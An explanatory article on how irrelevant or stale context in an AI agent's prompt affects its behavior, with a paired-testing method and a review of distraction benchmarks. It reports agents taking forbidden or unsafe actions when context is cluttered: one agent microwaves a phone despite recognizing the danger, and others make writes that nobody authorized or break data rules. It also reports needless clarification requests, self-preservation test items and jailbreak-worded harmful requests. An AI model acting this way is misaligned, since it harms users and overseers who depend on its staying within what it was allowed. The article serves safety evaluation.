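# Benign but irrelevant context as a source of agent misbehavior

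## What fills an AI agent's context and which parts are clutter

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line. Before each step, the model reads a text called its context, which, together with its training, determines what it does next. The context contains the user's request and the rules the agent must follow. It also tends to contain a lot of material irrelevant to the request, such as files the agent opened but didn't need, descriptions of tools it will never call, and text left over from a finished task. Nobody put this material there to do harm, but it can change what the agent does, including whether it refuses a request, follows a rule or takes an unsafe action.

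### The loop that fills the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the instructions and the request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and when the user replies, the new prompt includes the messages and tool calls from all earlier turns.

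By default, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This is mostly to reduce cost, because the provider can reuse computation from the last call only where the text is identical from the start. So if the working folder or the agent's permissions change mid-session, Codex leaves the old message in place and adds a new one at the end. The context then contains two statements about the folder or permissions, and the earlier one is no longer true.

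An agent's context includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the agent. It also includes tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counted about 55,000 tokens of these descriptions in a set-up of 58 tools from five services, all loaded before the conversation starts. (A token is roughly three quarters of an English word.) Many agents also load an instruction file, in which a team writes down how its project works. The request, the conversation so far and the tool outputs follow.

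Tool outputs usually take the most room. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up the largest share of the context, and kept growing, in real users' sessions with models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For coding agents, much of this is source code. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that file-reading operations accounted for 76.1% of the tokens when a small coding agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a standard set of software bugs. Code from an early round stays in the context for all later rounds, whether or not it turned out to matter.

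### Authority and compaction

An agent's context may contain conflicting instructions, so developers train models to follow an order of authority called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), where training on examples made a model much more robust than describing the ranking in a system message did. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by the application's developer, the user, and tools. If a developer sets up a math tutor that must not give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer, the model should keep tutoring. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, is stricter about tools and gives their output no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. OpenAI has since reorganized that document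 around five values, but Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing schemes assign authority by the role label of each message (system, user or tool). A message's rank therefore doesn't depend on its subject or on whether it is still true. For example, Codex passes the user's instruction files to the model under the user label, so a line that expired months ago has the same rank as the request the user just typed.

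A long session eventually reaches the limit of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The harness then performs compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or deletes them. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarize its own history. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but omits redundant tool outputs, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. A milder variant, which Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends for agents that use tools heavily, deletes only old tool results.

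Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction loses details whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, it could drop a ban on emailing outsiders that the user mentioned only once, at the start. The user may not notice the loss. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that users may not know which parts remain in the model's context.

### A test for clutter

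Clutter is material that nobody planted to do harm and that should not change the right action on the current task. The right action is what a careful person would do with only the context to go on, if they also knew which of its statements still hold. A passage that nobody planted to do harm is clutter if this person would do the same things with or without it, through to the end of the task.

Whether a passage is clutter has to be judged through the end of the task, because it can have no effect for fifty steps and then change what the agent does on the fifty-first. He et al. make the same point about compression, noting that information with little effect on the current action may become decisive several steps later. A ban on emailing outsiders is not clutter, even though it changes nothing while the agent reads source code. Passages also have to be deleted one at a time, because if a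 context contains the same ban twice, either copy is clutter only as long as the other remains.

The log of a finished task can be clutter. For example, an agent renamed a batch of reports in the morning, and the user now wants it to fix a bug. The right fix would be the same without the renaming log, so the log is clutter. But if the user gave a lasting instruction during the morning's work, such as never to touch the billing folder, that instruction has to stay in the context, and the rest of the log can be removed.

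Unused tool descriptions are easier to identify as clutter. The description of a calendar tool, for example, has no bearing on a bug fix. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a typical request needs three to five tools.

Whether a document about a different customer is clutter depends on what else it contains. Suppose the agent is working on one customer's refund and its search returns another customer's contract. The contract is clutter, and it is easy to confuse with the one the agent needs because both have dates, amounts and a refund clause. This makes it a hard distractor, whereas an unrelated text such as a soup recipe would be a random distractor. But if the document also quotes a refund policy that covers all customers, the policy is not clutter.

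So the same words can be clutter in one session and essential in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) similarly notes that the same email can be plain data in one context and an implied instruction to share project details with outsiders in another. An attacker's hidden instruction, or prompt injection, would also pass the deletion test, and only the first half of the definition excludes it.

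A rule that no longer holds is hard to classify. Suppose an instruction file contains the line "run all tests on server B", but last month the company turned server B into its live customer database. The line is relevant in the ordinary sense because it concerns the task at hand, although it is now wrong. It still meets the definition because nobody wrote it to cause damage, and a careful person who knows it has expired would avoid server B with or without it.

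Clutter should include stale rules as well as off-topic text, because stale rules are the leftovers an agent has most reason to obey. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction stops applying if it conflicts with a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the model suspects a mistake. A change in the outside world can make an instruction stale without producing a later message, so the model should keep following the instruction unless something in the context makes it look suspect. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI also wants the model to assume that the earlier context is still relevant if that is plausible. An agent that runs its tests on server B is therefore behaving more or less as its developers intended.

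### Worse work, broken rules and harmful actions

Clutter can cause three kinds of damage. Often the agent does worse work, such as taking a date from the wrong contract, missing a bug, or refusing a request it should have accepted. It may also break a standing rule, for example by sending a draft to a supplier when it is banned from emailing outsiders. Or it may take a harmful action, such as deleting customers' data.

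An agent can break a standing rule without hurting anyone, for example by exceeding a 100-word limit. The agent that tests on server B may wreck the customer database even though it follows every rule in its context. A benchmark that counts correct answers measures only the quality of the work, so a good score is weak evidence that the agent keeps its rules or acts safely.

### Breunig's four context failures

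Many discussions of the subject use four terms that Drew Breunig, who writes about data and AI, introduced in June 2025 in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*: confusion, distraction, clash and poisoning. These terms only partly match the idea of clutter.

Context confusion, in which superfluous content leads the model to a poor response, is the closest match. In Breunig's example, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed a query when given descriptions of 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although all 46 fitted within its context window. Larger models were already better at ignoring irrelevant content in 2025. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, still calls this failure "really pernicious" because unrelated facts influence the model in ways that people do not fully understand. Breunig keeps chatbot memory off because the model mixes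 up its notes on work with its notes on a project with a child.

Context distraction happens when the context grows so long that the model relies too much on it and too little on what it learned in training. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, for example, it tended to repeat old actions from its history once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. Clutter can make a context that long, but a context full of necessary text might have the same effect.

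A context clash is a conflict between parts of the context, such as a stale rule and its replacement. Two current rules can also clash, even though neither is clutter. Breunig's evidence comes from researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, who spread the information in a prompt over several messages. Scores fell by 39% on average, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models attempted answers before they had all the information, then relied on those attempts, which were still in the context.

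Poisoning occurs when an error, typically the model's own invention, gets into the context and the agent keeps coming back to it. In the original Pokémon Red, a thirsty guard wants lemonade, and in a later remake he wants tea. While playing the original, Gemini became convinced that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The tea technically counts as clutter, since nobody planted it and deleting it would not have changed the right move. But the model's own mistake caused the problem, and the remedy is to catch such mistakes, so poisoning is better kept apart from benign clutter, which was true or useful when it entered the context.

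### A session of 120,000 tokens

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a coding agent to fix an invoice export bug. By the time the agent is ready to test its fix, the context has reached 120,000 tokens.

| Part of the context | Tokens | Still needed | Clutter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Tool descriptions | 15,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Instruction file | 3,000 | 2,950 | 50 |
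| Request | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Tool outputs | 85,000 | 12,000 | 73,000 |
| Earlier finished task | 13,500 | 0 | 13,500 |
| Total | 120,000 | 21,450 | 98,550 |

The agent needs about 18% of what it reads. Leftover tool output makes up nearly three quarters of the clutter. The stale passage about server B is 50 tokens long, about 0.05% of the context.

Those 50 tokens may matter more than all the rest. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models a question and four short statements. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, an outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, and the prompt explained that newer statements replace older ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition and only 33 (44.6%) in the second. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from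 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer. The number of statements was the same in both conditions, so length cannot explain the drop. Extra text did some harm in a separate run, where accuracy on questions with no outdated version fell from 100% to 88.5% as the evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens.

These are small models, well behind the ones in current agents, and the statements were facts, not instructions. The outdated facts were also often true in the real world. Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "update" credited Thomas Kyd, so prior knowledge may partly explain why the models favored the outdated facts. A stronger model might well do better than either Qwen model. However, the models in the experiment had the correct statement in their context, while nothing in the invented session corrects the line about server B. Even if someone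 deleted the other 98,500 tokens of clutter, the agent could still run its tests on the live database.

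## How to test whether clutter changes an agent's behavior

To test whether the line about server B changes what an agent does, a team can run the same tasks with and without the line in the context and compare the agent's actions. This paired test takes many runs, because an agent can behave differently on two identical attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on the same 500 software bugs. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of bugs solved. Some variation remained at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always pick its most likely next token. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with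 "check the Django source code", and only the second fixed the bug.

### The paired test

1. Fix the model version, the harness, the tools and permissions, the starting files or mailbox, and the wording of the request.
2. Run each task in a clean context and in a cluttered one that differs only in the added text.
3. Grade each run as safe or unsafe by the actions the agent executed.
4. Count the tasks that were safe without the clutter and unsafe with it, and the tasks that changed the other way.

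The effect is the violation rate with clutter minus the rate without it. If *b* of *n* tasks turn unsafe when clutter is added and *c* turn safe, the effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, since tasks with the same result in both contexts cancel out.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines the harness as whatever determines what the model sees, how its actions run and when the episode ends. The harness has to stay the same when the clutter changes, because otherwise either change could explain a different result.

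Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this form in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, using skills, which are reusable written procedures for jobs such as uploading a file. They gave agents harmful requests with and without a few harmless skills. The agent should decline these requests either way, so the skills count as clutter, although they would be useful for an ordinary request. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. With a skill in its context, it put the phone in the microwave and turned the microwave on, despite having recognized the danger. For Qwen3-30B, 50 of the 151 runs that were safe without skills became unsafe with them, and 11 of the 165 unsafe runs became safe. Adding skills therefore raised the share of unsafe runs by (50 − 11)/316, or 12.3 percentage points.

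A team that already has a suspicious session can remove text from it and replay it. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations with the user's messages intact but the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Among 1,924 conversations with a pass-or-fail result, this turned 303 failures into passes and 195 passes into failures. The net gain is 5.6 percentage points, but about a quarter of the outcomes changed, so the results should include both counts. Replay is limited because a real user might have written something else after a different reply.

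### Choosing the clutter and the controls

The kind of clutter is the most important choice in designing the test. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a four-digit code in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small models to find it. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the rest of the context was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the rest was statements in the same format as the one with the code. A claim that an agent withstands 32,000 tokens of clutter therefore means little without a description of the clutter.

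The clutter used in a test can come from real logs or random tokens. Logs from the team's own sessions show whether the agent is at risk in the work it really does, so they are the better starting point for someone deciding whether to clean up a deployed agent's context. But a log adds length, familiar names and old commands all at once, so the test can't show which of them changed the agent's behavior. Random tokens are better for testing whether length alone disrupts the agent, because they contain no facts or commands to confuse it and are easy to generate at any length. However, agents rarely encounter such text, and an effect may come from its strangeness rather than its length.

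The test should use context lengths that occur in real sessions, because an effect may not show in a short context. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed easy and hard distractors in contexts of different lengths. At 4,000 tokens, raising the share of hard distractors in the added text from 0% to 10% changed Qwen2.5-7B's score on one set of questions from 89.0% to 89.5%. At 128,000 tokens, the same increase lowered its score from 87.0% to 72.5%.

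The position of the irrelevant text should also match the situation under test. Text before the request simulates leftovers from earlier work, and text after it simulates material that arrives later. For this reason, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tried both positions when padding tasks from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. In either case, the text the agent needs should stay in the same place in every version of a task.

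If an agent behaves worse in cluttered runs than in clean ones, the cause could be the clutter's content or just its length. A third set of runs, with neutral text of the same length, can distinguish between these causes. Zhang and colleagues ran this test across five models and three benchmarks. The average unsafe action rate was 43.1% with no added text, 39.1% with neutral text, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with skills that matched the request. Length can't explain the rise with matching skills, since neutral text of the same length slightly lowered the rate.

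Neutral text is hard to find. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of ordinary filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) compared Korean prose, English translations, symbols and lists as padding, and some models did much worse with the English text. It is safer to use two or three neutral texts and check whether the results agree. The texts should be the same length in the model's own tokens, because texts with equal word counts can have different token counts.

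The added text must also leave the right action unchanged. Before the runs, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis should read the request with and without the clutter and write down the right action for each. If the answers differ, the text is not clutter for that task and the pair must be dropped. Accidental hints are harder to catch. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, takes its random distractors from documents chosen to mislead on other questions. The random distractors therefore match the hard ones in length and origin, but a few are related to the question by chance, and these are left in as noise. A search for names, dates and file paths that appear in both the clutter and the task will find many such cases.

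### What to grade

An agent can do what the user asked and also do something the user never allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens in 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorized for that task. Of the 1,477 runs across 11 models that completed a task with unambiguous instructions, 60 (4.1%) also included an unauthorized change.

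In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply but also commented on an internal ticket about the same problem. A checker that looked only for the reply would have passed all four. A stray comment is minor, but the study measures whether the user allowed an action, not how much harm it did. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. A team should settle its own list of permitted actions before it sees any results.

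Unsafe runs can even get the best scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agents could use, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Counting only completed harmful tasks also misses some unsafe runs. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 24 of the 50 runs that turned unsafe never achieved the harmful goal, although the agent had taken a forbidden action. Broken bans and skipped required actions need separate counts, since *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that some models stop following the bans first.

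Refusal rate alone is ambiguous. An agent that refuses more harmful requests once its context is cluttered may have become more careful, or it may be so confused that it refuses everything. Pairing each harmful task with a benign twin on the same topic helps distinguish the two. *AgentHarm* includes such twins; one asks the agent to find the official website of the UK's consular office. If refusals rise only on the harmful tasks, the agent has become more cautious. If they rise on the twins as well, the clutter has probably made the agent worse at its job. The twins also help interpret a fall in the unsafe action rate, since an agent that can no longer use its tools properly will also do less damage.

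Tests on ordinary office tasks need a similar check, because an agent can avoid unauthorized writes by asking a question every time. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized writes in the smallest share of runs (5.5%) but asked for needless clarification most often, in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks.

If a program can't grade the agent's behavior, a second model may have to. It should see the request, the permitted actions and the actions taken, but not the clutter, which could sway it too. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), the ranking of models depended on which model graded them, but the effect of pressuring them did not. That is mildly encouraging for a paired test, which relies on a difference between conditions.

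### Working out whether the effect is real

Suppose a team runs 200 tasks in both contexts and gets these results.

| | Unsafe with clutter | Safe with clutter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe without clutter | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Safe without clutter | 18 | 142 | 160 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The violation rate rises from 20% to 26%, an effect of 6 points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 24 tasks whose result changed. If clutter had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 6 would be about 0.023. This p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the harm could be slight or serious.

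If the team treated the same results as two unrelated groups of 200 runs, the p-value would be about 0.15, and they might conclude that the clutter had no effect. Pairing helps because some tasks are dangerous in any context, and comparing each task with itself removes those differences between tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalyzed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

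Even so, 200 pairs is not many. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest effect that a paired test will detect 80% of the time as 2.8 × √(share of pairs that changed / number of pairs). Here that is 2.8 × √(0.12/200), or 6.9 points, so a test of this size will miss a true effect of 6 points more than one time in five.

Some of the 24 changes would have happened without any clutter, so a single changed task proves very little. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a rerun of one condition with nothing changed. Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. Random changes tend to balance out, so they don't bias the measured effect of clutter, but they do make it harder to detect. It is worth running the clean context twice to see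 how many there are.

If only one task matters, such as the invoice fix, there is nothing to pair, so the team has to repeat that task many times in each context and compare two independent rates. Suppose the violation rate is about 4% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. The number of runs needed in each context is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92)/0.04², which is about 550. A paired test over many tasks would need fewer, about 385 pairs if 6% of tasks turned unsafe and 2% turned safe. Kotawala shows that a common way of converting the output of software for unpaired tests into a number of pairs gives about half the right number, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

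A few runs without a violation are weak evidence that violations are rare. With zero violations in 27 runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/27), or about 10%. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports one group of 84 runs in which the agent never used a forbidden tool, and the upper limit is still 3.5%. Lowering the limit below 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation.

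A team with a fixed budget must choose between testing more tasks and running each task more times. More tasks make the result more likely to hold for other work, and more runs reduce the noise on the tasks tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 after a single run of five tasks. With three runs of each task, the lead shrank to 0.0035. Most of the original difference came from one task, which showed no difference on the rerun. For a broad question about clutter, it seems best to run as many different tasks as possible, then repeat the ones whose results changed.

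### Common mistakes

- **The clutter triggers compaction.** The added text pushes the context over the harness's limit. The token count then drops sharply partway through the cluttered runs but not the clean ones. The test is now measuring compaction.

- **Runs hit a limit.** An agent that runs out of steps or output tokens has less chance to do harm, so it can look safer than it is. The logs will show more runs ending at the limit in one context than in the other. In *Models Recall What They Violate*, 221 of 304 runs of Sonnet 4.6 hit an output cap at least once, although a rerun without the cap did not make the model's record any worse.

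- **Ungraded runs disappear.** *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) had to leave out 12.7% of one model's trials because the grader couldn't tell what the model had chosen, against 0.2% for two others. If clutter makes answers harder to read, the cluttered runs will have more gaps. A team can calculate the effect twice, counting the missing runs as safe and then as unsafe, to see whether the conclusion survives.

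- **The clean runs all come first.** The company hosting a model can change it without notice, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out. The violation rate will then drift between early and late runs in the same context. Alternating clean and cluttered runs spreads any such change over both.

- **The team tests only sessions that went wrong.** Some failures are bad luck and would disappear on a second attempt. If the original, cluttered session also goes better when it runs again, the clutter deserves less of the blame. The same goes for some of the 303 failures that Li and colleagues rescued.

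- **Repeats count as separate tasks.** Twenty tasks run ten times each are not 200 independent pairs, and the p-value will be too small. The sign is that a handful of tasks account for most of the changes. Averaging the runs of each task before testing avoids this, and near-copies of a task need the same treatment.

- **The team reports the strongest of many results.** Five kinds of clutter at three lengths and two positions make 30 comparisons, and one or two will probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A false alarm of this sort often shows up at one length and vanishes at the next. The team should name its main comparison in advance and correct the p-values of the rest.

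- **A high p-value passes for proof of safety.** If only five tasks change and all five turn unsafe, the exact test still gives a p-value of 0.06. The confidence interval is more informative. One that runs from −2 to +8 points does not rule out that clutter has doubled a violation rate of 4%.

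## Which distraction benchmark measures what

A team can start from a public benchmark instead of writing its own tasks. The benchmark's makers have already chosen the irrelevant text and tried to ensure that it doesn't change the right answer. Across benchmarks, this text ranges from a single sentence to many thousands of tokens of emails and course pages. Most benchmarks score answers to questions, so a drop in score is only indirect evidence of what an agent would do.

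### Two tests from 2023

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GSM-IC, a benchmark that adds one irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems. One problem gives facts about the ages of Jessica and Claire and asks how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which doesn't change the answer of 24. Varying the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence turned 100 problems into 58,052.

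"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tests Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models of the time, on grade-school math problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Of the problems these models solved without the extra sentence, they solved at most 18% with every kind of extra sentence. This measure is harsh because one wrong answer on any tested version of a problem counts as failure. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

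In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The rest were distractors that a search system chose for their similarity to the question. Models did best when the answer was in the first or last passages. At worst, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

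Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. Their models are long out of date, and Chroma did not find the position effect in 2025 when it tried 11 positions with newer models on a simple search task.

### Context Rot: finding one sentence in a long text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In its main experiments, a model has to find one sentence, the "needle", in a long text made of essays or research papers. Chroma kept the question and needle the same across eight text lengths, so a fall in accuracy must come from the added text.

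The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. In short texts, the better models found even the needles that had little in common with the question. As the text grew, their accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. An agent has the harder task when it looks for a "refund deadline" in a contract that only mentions a "return window".

Chroma then added sentences that nearly answer the question. One question asks for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle is to write every week. The distractors include the best advice from a college professor and the worst advice from the classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the distractors' effects differed more as the text got longer. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could not find the information, while GPT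 models often gave a confident wrong answer. For an agent, this difference may matter more than accuracy, because an agent that can't find a contract date will usually do less damage than one that acts on the wrong date.

In a third experiment, Chroma shuffled the sentences of the long text, which kept the topic but removed the argument. This consistently affected the models' performance, which is another reason to try several kinds of neutral text in a paired test.

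Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out a few relevant passages for a model to read instead of everything, so it benefits if customers believe long contexts are unreliable. But it published its code, so others can check the results. The greater limitation is that its benchmark tests finding a sentence, which is much simpler than most of what agents do.

### GSM-DC: arithmetic with up to fifteen distractors

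GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it can't measure the effect of adding more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with GSM-DC. Each GSM-DC problem is a network of quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on different campuses, in which some quantities depend on others. The quantities that the solution doesn't need are the distractors. Researchers can therefore set the number of distractors and the number of steps separately, and a program can check every line of the model's working.

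On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got all its working right 26% of the time with one distractor and 2% with fifteen. Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%. The drop was smaller on problems with fewer steps. These percentages are low partly because a single wrong equation, or a quantity used before the model has defined it, fails the whole problem. Final answers held up better, but for an agent the working matters too, since each step may be an action.

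*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the range to 50 distractors, but tests only small open models. On math problems, going from one distractor to 50 lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 80.0% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 92.5% to 91.0% for Qwen3-14B. Distractors that closely resembled the task lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0% on analogies and from 87.8% to 79.7% on math. On a third task, however, accuracy was higher with similar distractors (97.8%) than with dissimilar ones (93.8%).

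### NoisyBench: eleven datasets and three kinds of clutter

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared kinds of clutter across a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets. Three ask questions about supplied documents, three test reasoning, three test for bias or signs of misaligned goals, and two have an agent serve a shop's or an airline's customers using tools. Each dataset runs in four settings with the same 2,766 examples:

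- The clean setting adds nothing.
- The random-document setting adds unrelated reference texts.
- The random-chat setting adds unrelated conversations between real users and a chatbot.
- The hard-distractor setting adds text that resembles the task but doesn't help.

Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors, except in the document datasets, which came with their own. Lee and colleagues then had a language model check that each distractor neither changed nor revealed the answer, and discarded 2.7% of the examples.

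All seven models did worse with every kind of clutter, and hard distractors did the most harm to each of them.

| Model | Clean average | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
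| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise*, including the version in the ICLR listing, reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to the last model in the table, a small one. It also depends on a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this one result sharply lowers the average of all eleven scores. With an ordinary mean, the model's drop is about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary mean reduces the drop from 38.3% to about 29%.

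The results vary too much for an average to be very informative. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on one of the document datasets but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition math. On the shop tasks, it scored 74.8 without distractors, 70.4 with random documents, 40.0 with random chat and 25.2 with hard distractors. Random chat may do more harm than random documents on these tasks because the task is itself a conversation.

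The low scores on the tool tasks have another possible explanation. In these datasets, a second model plays the customer by following a script. In the paper's example from the airline tasks, the hard distractor is written in the same form as that script ("You are aware that your frequent flyer status..."). If the distractors were added to the script, some of the failures may come from confusing the simulated customer rather than the agent. Anyone who reuses NoisyBench should check which of the two models receives the distractors.

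NoisyBench has no setting with neutral text of the same length as its distractors, so it can't fully separate the effect of content from that of length. But Lee and colleagues found that, at the same total length, a mix of several kinds of distractor did more harm than any single kind, which length alone can't explain.

#### Did random text cause misalignment?

Lee and colleagues write that random distractors alone "are sufficient to bypass guardrails and induce misalignment", but their results table shows that the scores they cite as evidence were measured with hard distractors. The scores come from BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks which of them did well in high school, and the right answer is that there is no way to know. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents,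 the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat 84.0 and 85.0.

Other results in the same table support the claim better. One dataset contains multiple-choice questions meant to detect a desire for self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on it fell from 84.4 to 53.7 with random chat, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 84.7 to 49.5 with random documents. DeepSeek-R1, however, scored 100 both with and without random documents.

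A question in this dataset counts as correct if at least one of eight attempts is right. A model that guessed at random would almost always pick the right option at least once, so guessing can't explain such low scores. The model either kept choosing a wrong option or repeatedly failed to give a usable answer. The scores don't show which, and only the first would be misalignment.

The claim about guardrails has less support. Lee and colleagues also gave four models harmful requests worded to get past their safety training. Adding random documents or chat raised the refusal rate in five of the eight comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, random chat raised it from 42.0% to 57.5%. Refusals of harmless questions stayed about the same or fell, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer in general.

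#### Tools and remedies

Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, along with a workflow for planning several steps. This raised scores in the clean setting but lowered them in all three cluttered settings. They suggest that agents rely too readily on what their tools return, carry errors from one step to the next, and run more searches that bring in more clutter. This is plausible, but the experiment added the tools and the planning together, so it can't show which of them lowered the scores.

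The paper also tests several remedies. Prompts that told the model how to find the relevant material changed the average scores of the two Qwen models by about 6% at most, and sometimes lowered them. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered those scores by 29% to 41%, which the paper attributes to the models forgetting skills they already had. Three automated methods for rewriting the prompt or keeping notes also hardly helped, and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

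Reinforcement learning worked better. Rewarding only correct answers raised the Qwen averages by 2% to 28%. Lee and colleagues then added a "rationale-aware" reward. The model must copy or paraphrase the useful part of its context between two markers, and it receives an extra reward if a second model judges that it chose the right material. Adding this reward gave the best average for every model and every kind of clutter.

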